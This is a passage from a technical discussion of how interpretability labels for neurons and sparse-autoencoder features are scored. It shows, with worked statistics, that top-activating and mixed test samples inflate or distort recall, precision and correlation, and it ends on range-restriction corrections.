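The match rate uses only the first column of the table, so it stays at 0.95 however much the other two change. If the label fitted no inactive tokens, precision would be 1 and the correlation 0.59. If it fitted 150,000 of them, precision would be 0.002 and the correlation 0.02. Recall could be anything from 0.095 to 0.995, depending on the middle column.

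A match rate exceeds recall whenever the label fits strong activations more often than weak ones. Most of the evidence in the previous section suggests that labels do this, but it isn't always true. Where a label holds equally well over the whole range, as Anthropic's DNA label nearly seems to, the match rate is a good estimate of recall, though it still gives no information about precision.

### The correlation can fall without any loss of spread

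A researcher could also use those 100 tokens to compute the correlation between activation strength and whether the label fits. If the five misfits are scattered at random among the 100, the label has a match rate of 0.95 but a correlation of about zero. Over the full million tokens, the correlation is 0.26, assuming that activations follow the exponential stand-in from the first section and that fit is unrelated to strength within each column of the table.

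The spread has not shrunk, even though this looks like range restriction. Cutting off the lower part of an exponential distribution leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so the top tenth of the active tokens vary as much as all the active tokens do. Relative to the active tokens, $u$ is 1, and the formula implies that the correlation in the top tenth should be 0.33, the same as among all the active tokens. Relative to all million tokens, $u$ is about 22, and the formula gives 0.99.

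Neither figure is close to zero, because the slope is not constant. The label fits 0.15% of inactive tokens, 28% of the weaker active ones and 95% of the strongest, so the share has hardly any room to rise as activation increases further. Some flattening is unavoidable for a good label, because a share cannot exceed 1. Gross and Fleischman mention that in test data, too, the slope often flattens and the scatter narrows at extreme values.

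Testing only on top-activating tokens can also raise the correlation for a bad label. Suppose a label fits only the 20 strongest tokens. Its correlation with activation strength is 0.49 over the whole corpus and 0.80 among the top 100 tokens. The label misses 980 of the 1,000 active tokens in the corpus, but only 80 of those are in the top 100, and they are all weaker than the tokens it fits. The rule that selecting the top lowers a correlation therefore doesn't carry over to sparse features, because the selection can raise the correlation for a label that is much too narrow while lowering it for one that fits nearly all the top tokens.

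### Why judging top examples measures only recall

The proof by Oikarinen and colleagues that a match rate is recall takes only a few lines. For each input $i$, let $B_i$ be 1 if the activation is in the chosen top fraction and 0 otherwise, and let $L_i$ be 1 if at least half of the raters say that the label fits. The match rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i B_i L_i}{\sum_i B_i}.$$

The numerator counts the true positives. The denominator counts all active inputs, which are the true positives plus the false negatives, so the fraction is recall. Inputs with $B_i = 0$ drop out of both sums.

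In this proof, "active" means "in the chosen top fraction". For the invented feature, recall is 0.95 and precision is 0.05 (95 out of 1,845) when only the top 100 tokens count as active. When every nonzero activation counts, recall falls to 0.345 and precision rises to 0.19. A researcher who reports the match rate on top-activating inputs as recall is therefore counting only those inputs as active.

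Oikarinen and colleagues include some of their own earlier work among the studies that measured only recall or something close to it. They illustrate the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the two dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". Intersection over union, the last column below, is the number of images where the neuron is active and the label fits, divided by the number where the neuron is active, the label fits, or both.

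| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, because all three active images show animals. "Picture" would also get a perfect score. Precision doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet" on it.

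### Two tests for a score

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that any evaluation score should pass. Both tests start with a correct label and make it less accurate in a known way.

The *missing-labels test* makes the label too narrow by changing each "fits" verdict to "does not fit" with probability $1/2$, which removes about half of the fits. The *extra-labels test* makes the label too broad by changing each "does not fit" verdict to "fits" with probability $F/(N-F)$, which on average doubles the number of fits. Both changes make the label worse, so a useful score should drop.

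The paper rescales every score to run from 0 to 1 and reports the share of neurons for which the score drops by more than 0.001. A score passes if this share exceeds 90% on all versions of the tests. One version uses real neurons and other units from eight settings in vision and language. The other uses idealised neurons whose activations exactly match concepts that occur in anywhere from about half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

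| Score | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, idealised | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.73% | 0% | 99.81% | 100% |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.41% | 100% | 99.92% | 100% |

The zeros in the recall row follow from the definition of recall, so any experiment would produce them. Recall is the number of active inputs the label fits, divided by the total number of active inputs. That total doesn't depend on the label, so broadening a label to fit additional inputs can only raise recall or leave it unchanged.

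The same damage can be done to the label from the million-token example:

| Score | Original label | Half the fits removed | Number of fits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate on the top 100 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.345 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Precision | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| On/off correlation | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Only the correlation falls in both columns.

Real labels may not go wrong by picking up inputs at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test on the 1,000 class neurons of an image classifier. This time they replaced each correct class with the next broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Recall again dropped for none of the neurons.

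They also tested how well each score ranks correct labels above wrong ones for neurons whose function is already known. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for random guessing. The area averaged 0.88 for correlation over all inputs and 0.67 for recall. Most of the neurons tested were in a network's final layer, where the designers fix what each one stands for, and the paper warns that hidden neurons may behave differently. The algebra behind the extra-labels result holds for any layer.

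Oikarinen and colleagues connect the two kinds of distortion to labels that are too narrow or too broad. A label is too narrow if it names only one of a neuron's several meanings. It is too broad if it leaves out the context, such as "bird" for a neuron that is active only on flying birds, or if it names something the top examples merely happen to share. Testing only on top-activating inputs cannot detect a label that is too broad, and it detects one that is too narrow only if the label misses inputs in the top range. In the invented example, the 650 weaker activations that the label misses do not affect its match rate.

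### How real labels fare

He and colleagues describe a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". Their method proposed a much narrower label, the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the new label activated the feature more strongly than anything in its published record, while texts written to fit the old label did not activate it. If the narrower label is right, a judge looking only at the top examples could still correctly mark them all as fitting the old label, because "hates" is a third-person singular verb.

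Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error on a larger scale. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. OpenAI had claimed that labels in this group gave a good account of top-activating behaviour. To find labels that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each label, put each in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active on it. To find labels that were too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it.

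Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday". The recall figure is somewhat harsh, because any activation above zero counted, and an ordinary neuron can be slightly above zero on a lot of unrelated text. The precision figure is harder to explain this way, since the neuron was not even weakly active on about a third of the inputs its label covered. But precision on a corpus could be higher or lower, because GPT-3.5's lists may not contain words in the proportions people use them.

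Sparse features have recall problems as well. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trains a model to write texts that strongly activate a given feature, then derives a label from them. These labels fitted 38% of the held-out passages on which the feature was active, compared with 71% for labels derived from corpus text. The paper attributes the gap to a lack of variety in the generated texts. By its measure, eight generated texts were equivalent to 2.2 distinct texts, while eight texts from a corpus search were equivalent to 2.9. Both percentages measure recall, so they don't show how often the labels fit passages on which the feature is inactive.

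Some studies try to make up for the missing inactive inputs by giving the judge stricter instructions. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model reads a feature's activating examples and marks each 1 if the label covers it and 0 if not, so the score is effectively a match rate on those examples. The judge's prompt includes instructions to be conservative with vague labels such as "things" or "important words" and to rate how specific the label is. This should catch "picture" as a label for the pet neuron, but probably not "third-person singular verbs", which is specific yet still much too broad.

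Top-only testing persists mainly because it requires fewer judgments. Oikarinen and colleagues note that recall requires judgments only on the active inputs, whereas most other scores require them on every input. Rater error also distorts top-only scores less. In their study of crowd-sourced evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If a rater made random errors at that rate while grading a perfect label for the one-in-a-thousand feature, the measured match rate on top tokens would be 0.87. Over the whole corpus, the rater would wrongly mark about 130,000 inactive tokens as fitting, and the measured correlation would be only 0.07 even though the label is perfect. A researcher who gives up top-only testing therefore also needs a way to deal with rater error.

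### Passages and tokens

The calculations so far assume that the researcher selects and grades individual tokens. In simulation tests, researchers usually select whole passages and compute the correlation over the tokens inside them. Cunningham and colleagues took one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and had a language model simulate the feature's activation on every token in ten of those fragments, 640 tokens in all. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows the same protocol. The ten fragments can be top-activating, random or a mixture, and the mixture is the default. When they are all top-activating, the score depends on whether the researcher selects whole passages or individual tokens.

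A fragment gets into the top group because of its strongest token, and the feature may be inactive on the other 63. Suppose that it is, and treat the feature as simply on or off. A variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens in the corpus and on one token in 64 in the sample,

$$u = \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{64}\cdot\tfrac{63}{64}}}{\sqrt{0.001 \cdot 0.999}} = \frac{0.124}{0.0316} \approx 3.9.$$

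Although the sample consists entirely of top passages, the activation varies almost four times as much as it does in the corpus, which is range enhancement. With four active tokens per fragment, $u$ would be 7.7. The value of $u$ peaks at about 16 when half the tokens are active, and would fall to zero only if the feature were active on every token.

Suppose that each of the invented feature's 100 strongest tokens is in a separate fragment. The sample then has 6,400 tokens, 100 of them active. The label fits 95 of the active tokens. If it fits inactive tokens at the same rate as in the rest of the corpus, it also fits about nine of those. Precision is then 0.91 and the on/off correlation is 0.93, compared with 0.19 and 0.25 in the corpus.

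If the 100 active tokens had been typical, the label would have fitted about 35 of them, and the correlation would have been 0.52. Oversampling active tokens therefore accounts for the rise from 0.25 to 0.52, and choosing the strongest ones accounts for the rest of the increase. The attenuation formula, with $u$ = 3.9 and $R$ = 0.25, overestimates the correlation from oversampling alone, giving 0.71, because it assumes constant scatter. Whether the label fits varies a lot among active tokens and hardly at all among inactive ones.

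The assumption about inactive tokens favours the label. Words near a strong activation tend to be on the same subject, so an overly broad label may fit more of them than it would fit elsewhere. With one such false positive in every fragment, the correlation would be 0.67. Reducing it to the corpus value of 0.25 would take about eleven per fragment, which is unlikely for a label that names a word but possible for one that names a topic. The formula does not account for these false positives. Most tokens are in the sample because of a neighbour's activation rather than their own, so selection no longer depends on $x$ alone.

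Detection tests use the same passages but score each one as a whole. If each fragment in the corpus had at most one active token, 6.4% of fragments would be active, compared with all of them in the top-only sample. The on/off activation does not vary in that sample, so $u$ is zero and the correlation is undefined. False positives are impossible, so precision is 1 for any label that fits at least one fragment. The same hundred fragments therefore give extreme range restriction if the researcher scores passages and strong enhancement if the researcher scores tokens. A reader who knows only that a label was tested on top-activating text cannot tell which way the correlation has moved.

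### The direction of distortion, score by score

Unless a row is marked otherwise, the figures below are for the invented feature and label. That label fits strong activations better than weak ones, and the directions assume the same of the label under test.

| Score | What the researcher grades | Top-only value | Corpus value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate, read as recall | Single tokens | 0.95 | 0.345 | Up |
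| Precision | Single tokens | 1 | 0.19 | Up, because the sample has no inactive tokens |
| On/off correlation | Single tokens | Undefined | 0.25 | None, because every token is active |
| Balanced accuracy or AUROC | Single tokens | Undefined | 0.67 | None, because both need inactive tokens |
| Correlation with activation strength | Single tokens | About 0 | 0.26 | Down here, but up for a label that fits only the very strongest tokens |
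| Correlation, normally distributed activations | Single tokens, top 1% | 0.18 | 0.50 | Down |
| Precision | All tokens in top passages | 0.91 | 0.19 | Up |
| On/off correlation | All tokens in top passages | 0.93 | 0.25 | Up, unless the label fits many inactive tokens nearby |

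## Mixing top-activating and random inputs

Testing a label only on top-activating tokens cannot show that it also fits text on which the feature is inactive. Adding random inputs can expose such errors. But activations then vary much more in the sample than in the corpus, which raises the correlation between actual and simulated activations.

### The OpenAI design

Later simulation studies took their mixture of inputs from Bills and colleagues, who scored each label on the pooled tokens of five top-activating excerpts and five random ones.

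Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, give two reasons for including the top excerpts. Neurons activate rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain too few activations to test a label. Many neurons also have several unrelated meanings, so no short label could predict their activations on random text. Bills and colleagues wanted to know whether their method would work if the second problem were solved, so in addition to scores on random text alone, they reported top-and-random scores, which were higher.

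A top-and-random score therefore measures how good the label would be if the neuron had only the meaning that its strongest activations suggest. This is useful to know, but a label can score well and still poorly predict the neuron's activations on ordinary text.

### Extreme groups

Psychologists have used a similar design since at least 1900, when Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent and the six least intelligent children in a class of 32. In *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) explain that the design is useful when one variable is easy to measure and another is harder. Researchers can measure the easy one for everybody, then measure the harder one only for people with the highest and lowest scores on it. This gives a more powerful test than measuring the same number of people picked at random. Label testing is similar, because recording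 activations takes much less compute than simulating them.

The extra power comes from the wider spread, which also inflates the correlation. Under the assumptions of the previous section, selecting on the activation $x$ changes neither the slope nor the scatter, so the same formula, $r = uR/\sqrt{1 - R^2 + u^2R^2}$, applies with a spread ratio $u$ above 1.

If a researcher tests only the top and bottom quarters of a normal distribution, $u$ is 1.36, and a population correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.62. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, notes that the inflation is greatest for correlations near 0.5 and shrinks as the correlation approaches 0 or 1. A label with no relation to its feature therefore scores zero on average, no matter how extreme the sample is.

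Preacher and colleagues advise against treating such a correlation as an estimate for the population or entering it in a meta-analysis. They cite Leonard Feldt, who in 1961 recommended using extreme groups only to test whether a linear relation exists, not to measure its strength. To measure strength, Preacher and colleagues suggest testing the full range or reporting the slope, which selection on $x$ does not bias. The slope is less useful for labels because a simulator's scale is arbitrary. Doubling every simulated activation doubles the slope without improving the label.

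A top-and-random sample has one extreme group and one random group. To find its spread, measure activations in population standard deviations from the population mean. Let $t$ be the share of the sample that comes from the top, and let $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance of the activations there. Then

$$u^2 = t\,\sigma_t^2 + (1-t) + t(1-t)\,\mu_t^2.$$

The first two terms are the spread within each group, and the last is the spread that comes from the gap between them. In the top 1% of a normal distribution, the mean is 2.67 and the variance is 0.097. With half the sample from the top,

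$$u^2 = 0.05 + 0.50 + 1.78 = 2.32,$$

so $u$ is 1.52, and a population correlation of 0.50 becomes

$$r = \frac{1.52 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{0.75 + 2.32 \times 0.25}} = 0.66.$$

| Source of the top half | $u$ | $r$ when $R$ = 0.50 | $r$ when $R$ = 0.80 | $r$ when $R$ = 0.50, with no random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.16 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 1.52 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.84 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.15 |

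A label whose true correlation is 0.50 would score 0.18 on the top 1% alone and 0.66 on an equal mix of top-1% and random inputs. Both scores move further from 0.50 as the top group becomes more extreme.

In the 1% case, the gap between the two groups supplies about three quarters of the variance, so most of the score depends on telling top inputs from random ones. The mixture saves compute because the power to detect a linear relation depends on $u^2$ times the number of inputs, so 100 mixed inputs give about as much power as 230 random ones. But researchers who publish a simulation score usually want to measure how well a label works, and Feldt ruled out that purpose.

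### Sparse features lose their middle range

If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, it is inactive on almost all randomly chosen tokens. The random half of the sample then forms the low extreme, which makes the sample a true extreme-groups design, with weak activations missing from the middle. Preacher and colleagues warn that such a design hides any nonlinearity in the omitted range.

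The invented label from the previous section fits 95 of the feature's 100 strongest activations but also 1,500 inactive tokens in a million, and its on/off correlation over the whole corpus is only 0.25. In a sample of the 100 strongest tokens and 100 random ones, the correlation is 0.95. The random tokens include, on average, only 0.1 active tokens and 0.15 false positives. If the label fit twice as many tokens, with the extra ones chosen at random, the correlation would fall from 0.25 to 0.18 over the corpus but by only 0.002 in the mixed sample.

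Grading all the tokens in whole excerpts, as Bills and colleagues did, helps a little. With one active token in each 64-token excerpt, the top excerpts alone gave a correlation of 0.93. Adding 100 random excerpts brings in 6,400 more tokens, about ten of them false positives, and lowers the correlation to 0.87. That is a change in the right direction, but less than a tenth of the way to 0.25.

### Errors that five random excerpts miss

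Huang and colleagues audited 300 labels that had all scored at least 0.8 on this mixture, and found that precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired labels and neurons. The labels were therefore informative but often wrong in ways a reader would not expect. One neuron, labelled as active on four-digit years, was active on "1959" but not on "2003". Another, labelled as active on the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, was active on Einstein's name but not on Stephen Hawking's.

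Huang and colleagues explain how such a label can get a high score. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so only the random ones are likely to expose the error. If a fraction $n$ of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

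$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n.$$

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the random excerpts in a test have a 0.5% chance of including one that does. The other 99.5% of the time, the label can get a perfect score despite its error. A researcher would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by building test sentences from the label itself, so about half of the sentences for this label would contain "2001".

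This argument is sound for rare concepts but not for common ones. The label "the word 'stop'" from the first section fits 4,000 tokens in a million, but the feature is active on only 1,000 of them. Ten excerpts contain 640 tokens. If each of the five top excerpts has one active token and the random ones have none, the other 635 tokens will include about two false positives. The error is visible in the sample but looks smaller than it is, because the sample has five true positives and two false ones, whereas the corpus has three false positives for every true one. The correlation is 0.84 in the sample and 0.50 in the corpus. EleutherAI used the same example to argue that simulation scoring favours recall, since a simulator could mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation.

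The mixture does not account for all of the gap between scores of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.56. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, while a correlation gives most weight to strong activations. They also measured precision on sentences written by a language model, and OpenAI had warned that a high-scoring label might do very poorly on text unlike that used to score it. To isolate the effect of the mixture, a researcher has to change the test sample while keeping the labels and the feature the same.

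### The mixture on labels of known quality

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests in which they made a correct label too narrow or too broad and checked whether its score dropped. Their mixed sample had 50 inputs, 25 from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 chosen at random.

Testing on the mixture detected most labels that were too narrow. The correlation fell for 88% of real neurons on the mixture, compared with 99% on all inputs. The mixture was much worse at detecting labels that had been made too broad. The correlation on the mixture fell for only 60.3% of real neurons and 43.6% of idealised neurons, compared with 99.9% of real neurons on all inputs.

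The arithmetic is much the same as in the "2001" example. Suppose that a concept occurs in one input out of 1,000 and the neuron matches it perfectly. A label that fits twice as many inputs is wrong on another one in 1,000, which cuts the correlation over the whole dataset from 1 to 0.71. Among 25 random inputs, the chance of finding even one of these errors is 2.5%, and one error lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.96. The average drop is therefore about 0.001, which is roughly the smallest drop the test counts. This makes the problem worst for rare concepts. In the idealised version of the test, every score except recall detected the broader label when the neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs.

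Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of sample in their ranking test on neurons of known function. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Score | All inputs | Top-and-random |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 0.661 |
| Rank correlation | 0.085 | 0.342 |

At 0.672, recall did as well as a correlation on the mixture, even though half of the mixture's inputs were random.

The comparison is a little unfair to the mixture, which used 50 inputs while the full correlation used the whole dataset. A uniform sample of 50 would often contain no example of the concept and would also do badly. The experiment shows how much is lost by replacing the full dataset with a small mixture, but it doesn't show that a small uniform sample would be better. The mixture even does better in the second row of the table, because a rank correlation over all inputs depends mostly on how the inactive inputs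 happen to rank among themselves, and the mixture leaves most of those out.

The weakness matters more when someone optimises for the score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to label than single neurons, alternating between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to raise its score. In the layer they studied, the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A gain this large may well reflect directions with clearer meanings, but it needs checking on a broader sample, because maximising this score does little to exclude a direction whose label also fits a lot of text that doesn't activate it.

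### Credit for telling passages apart

In a mixed sample, a simulator can get part of its score without identifying the right tokens. If it predicts high values for every token in the top passages and low values for every token in the random ones, the correlation will be positive. Chen measured how much of the score a simulator can get this way.

The method separates variation between passages from variation within them. Let $\eta$ be the correlation between the activation of each token and the mean activation of its passage, and let $\hat\eta$ be the same quantity for the simulated activations. Let $r_b$ be the correlation between the true and simulated passage means, and $r_w$ the correlation between the tokens' true and simulated deviations from those means. Then the ordinary pooled correlation is

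$$r = r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}.$$

The first term rewards predicting which passages are more active, and the second rewards predicting which tokens are more active within a passage. If a simulator gives every token in a passage the same value, the second term is zero and $\hat\eta$ is 1. Its score is then $r_b\,\eta$, which is at most $\eta$ and equals $\eta$ if the simulator's values are the true passage means.

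Chen computed these quantities for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, using the passages, labels and simulations that OpenAI had released. Predicting each passage's true mean activation for every token in it would score 0.288 on average. A real simulator would not have the true means, so 0.288 is an upper limit for predictions that vary only between passages. GPT-4's simulator, which was given the labels and predicted every token separately, scored 0.160. A cruder rule, predicting 1 for every token in the five top passages and 0 elsewhere, scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. This rule relies on OpenAI's files listing those five passages first, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it was not given the file order. The comparison shows only that a score of 0.2 on such a sample is not evidence that a simulator can locate a neuron's activations within a passage.

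The amount of passage-level credit depends on the feature. Suppose that half of the passages are top ones, that the feature is equally active on a share $q$ of their tokens, and that it is inactive everywhere else. The formula for $\eta$ then reduces to

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{q}{2-q}}.$$

If the feature is active on one token out of 64, as a feature for a rare word might be, $\eta$ is 0.09. It rises to 0.38 if the feature is active on 16 of the 64, and to 1 if it is active on all of them. A label for a topic can therefore score highly just by identifying the right passages, while a label for a word has to identify the right tokens.

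Splitting the score also shows where one simulator's lead over another comes from. Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, on the same 400 neurons. Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 more than GPT-4. Of that lead, 0.027 came from telling passages apart and 0.010 from finding the right tokens within them. A mixed sample does not always produce this pattern. On a new set of 64-token passages, half activating and half random, for 49 sparse features of a smaller model, Jev scored 0.331, of which 0.285 came from within passages. Giving Jev another feature's label cut the score to 0.013, which shows that the score depended on the labels.

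Chen does not regard passage-level credit as a defect, because a label that correctly names the contexts in which a feature is active deserves credit for picking out those passages. This is fair, and a topic label may convey little other information. However, the test gives this ability too much weight, because top passages make up half of the test but only a tiny part of the corpus. A simulator that recognises them therefore gets far more credit than it would on ordinary text.

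### Inflated scores and rankings

Chen also distinguishes the level of a score from the order in which scores rank features, and says nobody has shown published orderings to be wrong. If $u$ were the same for every feature, the formula for $r$ would raise all the correlations without changing their order. But $u$ is the spread in the sample divided by the spread in the corpus, and a rare feature has a smaller spread in the corpus. Two features with similar activations in the test passages can therefore have very different values of $u$, and the mixture will inflate the score of the rarer feature's label more.

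There is little direct evidence on rankings. Chen compared Jev's scores for 49 features on two test sets: short snippets stored on Neuronpedia, most of which have the strongest activation in the middle, and longer passages cut at random positions. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and the analysis did not show that the position of the activation had distorted the ranking. Chen then planted an artificial cue to test whether the analysis could detect a distortion, and it detected none in 200 tries. But the cue had hardly changed the ranking, so the analysis's power to detect a real distortion remains unknown. The analysis also concerned the position of activations within passages, so it provides little evidence on whether mixing top-activating and random passages changes the ranking.

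The level of the scores did differ between the two sets. Jev averaged 0.478 on the short snippets and 0.331 on the longer passages. An obvious suspect was the position of the strongest activation, since a simulator might simply guess the middle token. To check, Chen cut new passages for 43 of the features in four ways:

| | Strongest activation in the middle | Random position |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | 0.462 | 0.471 |
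| 64 tokens | 0.380 | 0.385 |

Shorter passages raised the score by 0.084, and centring the activation lowered it by 0.006. The gap followed passage length.

Range enhancement would produce an effect in this direction, although Chen did not test that explanation. Most features had 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. If each activating passage had a single active token, cutting the passages from 64 tokens to 17 would raise the share of active tokens from 1.25% to 4.7% and nearly double the spread. According to the formula, the correlation would then rise from 0.385 to about 0.62, but it rose only to 0.471. Longer passages probably contain more than one active token, and the formula assumes constant scatter, which does not hold here. Short passages may also be easier for simulators to judge.

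Whatever the cause, a label's score can rise by eight points when the excerpt is shorter. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the settings of labelling and scoring systems affected scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. If two papers use different mixtures or excerpt lengths, comparing their published averages cannot show whose labels are better. Using the same settings removes this source of variation but not the inflation that both samples share.

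### Balanced detection sets

Test sets for detection, such as the one Paulo and colleagues used, usually contain similar numbers of active and inactive passages. EleutherAI's original version used 50 active passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random inactive ones. Sampling the whole range includes the weak activations that a top-and-random sample omits, but active passages are still far more common in the test than in the corpus.

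This does not distort every score. Balanced accuracy gives active and inactive passages equal weight, however many of each the test contains. If the researcher samples fairly within each group, it has the same expected value in the test as in the corpus. Precision does not, because it compares the number of true positives with the number of false ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of passages on which the feature is active, $s$ the share of active passages that the label fits, and $f$ the share of inactive passages that it fits. Then

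$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A label might fit 90% of active passages ($s = 0.90$) and wrongly fit 2% of inactive ones ($f = 0.02$). In medical testing, this would be a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

| Share of passages that are active | Balanced accuracy | Precision | On/off correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
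| 1% | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

In a balanced test, the feature is active on 98% of the passages that the label fits. If the feature is active on only 0.1% of the corpus's passages, that figure drops to 4% across the corpus. The label's error rates are the same in both cases, but the corpus has 999 inactive passages for every active one. The label wrongly fits 2% of those, or about 20 false positives for each active passage.

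The relevant base rate is the share of passages in which the feature is active, which can be much higher than the share of tokens. A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens could be active in as many as 6.4% of 64-token passages, and at that rate the same label would have a precision of 0.75. Reports of a detection score should include the base rate for passages of the length used in the test.

A balanced test also cannot measure a small false-positive rate accurately. If a label wrongly fits none of 100 random inactive passages, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). With EleutherAI's 20 inactive passages, the limit is 14%. If the feature is active on 0.1% of passages, a 3% rate would mean a precision of about 0.03, even if the label fitted every active passage. A label can therefore get a perfect detection score even though the feature is inactive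 on nearly all the ordinary passages the label fits.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, but for a rare feature it barely changes when a label makes errors that greatly reduce precision. When Oikarinen and colleagues made correct labels too broad, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of real neurons, and AUROC for 59%. They used the whole dataset, so a small or skewed sample can't explain the result. If a concept occurs in one input out of 1,000, a label that covers twice as many inputs as it should has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0005 but precision from 1 to 0.5.

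### Hard negatives

EleutherAI acknowledged that random inactive passages are a weak test of precision and expected the problem to grow as features become sparser and more specific. One remedy is to use hard negatives, which are inactive passages that resemble active ones. To find them, EleutherAI took passages that activated features with decoder directions close to that of the feature under test. The label should exclude these passages, but similar features are often active on the same passage, which then isn't a counterexample. EleutherAI had not fully solved this problem and put the results in an appendix.

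Hard negatives make it much easier to tell whether a label is too broad, but they can't be used to measure how often the label fits inactive tokens in the corpus. In a million tokens, the label "the word 'stop'" fits all 1,000 active ones and 3,000 inactive ones. When the label is tested on equal numbers of active and random inactive tokens, its precision is 0.997. If the inactive tokens are all hard negatives, in this case instances of "stop" in the wrong context, precision is 0.5. Precision in the corpus is 0.25, so even the hard test overstates it. If "stop" occurred in the wrong context only 100 times in a million tokens, precision in the corpus would be 0.91, and the hard test would understate it by still giving 0.5. The test gives the same result in both cases because the researcher fixed the number of hard negatives in advance. To combine hard and random negatives in a single score,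 a researcher would first have to know how common each kind is in the corpus.

A label can also fail on a near miss because the feature itself is inactive on some text that belongs to its concept, as the neuron for scientists' names was on "Stephen Hawking". *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this without using a label. A language model reads a feature's activating examples and writes similar texts, and the researchers record how often the feature is active on them. A feature counts as sensitive only if it is consistently active on new texts that human judges cannot tell apart from the originals. If it is often inactive on such texts, a more careful label is unlikely to help, because readers cannot see what separates the active texts from the inactive ones.

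## Correcting a score after selection, and when that fails

If a known formula describes how selection changes a correlation, a researcher can invert it to estimate the correlation in the whole population. Psychologists have done this for a century. The same algebra applies to feature labels, and one of its assumptions holds better for them than in psychology. But the other assumptions usually fail for sparse features, sometimes so badly that the corrected score is less accurate than the uncorrected one.

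### Thorndike's Case 2

Pearson derived the first formulas in 1903, in a paper on how natural selection changes the variability and correlation of organs. Lawley extended the theory in 1943 to selection on several variables at once. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike set out three cases in his book *Personnel Selection*, and most later work uses his numbering. Cases 1 and 2 cover direct selection, which uses one of the two variables in the correlation. Case 3 covers indirect selection, which uses a third variable. Le and Schmidt describe Case 2 as by far the most widely used.

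Case 2 is the attenuation formula solved for the population correlation $R$. Selection multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by the spread ratio $u$, so the correction divides by $u$:

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{1-R^2}} = \frac{1}{u}\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + u^2(1-r^2)}}.$$

In the top 1% of a normal distribution, $u$ is 0.311, and a population correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.177 (0.18 in the earlier table). The correction reverses this:

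$$R = \frac{0.177}{\sqrt{0.031 + 0.097 \times 0.969}} = \frac{0.177}{0.353} = 0.50.$$

*Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) gives a milder example from hiring. If selection halves the standard deviation of test scores and the correlation among the people hired is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.53.

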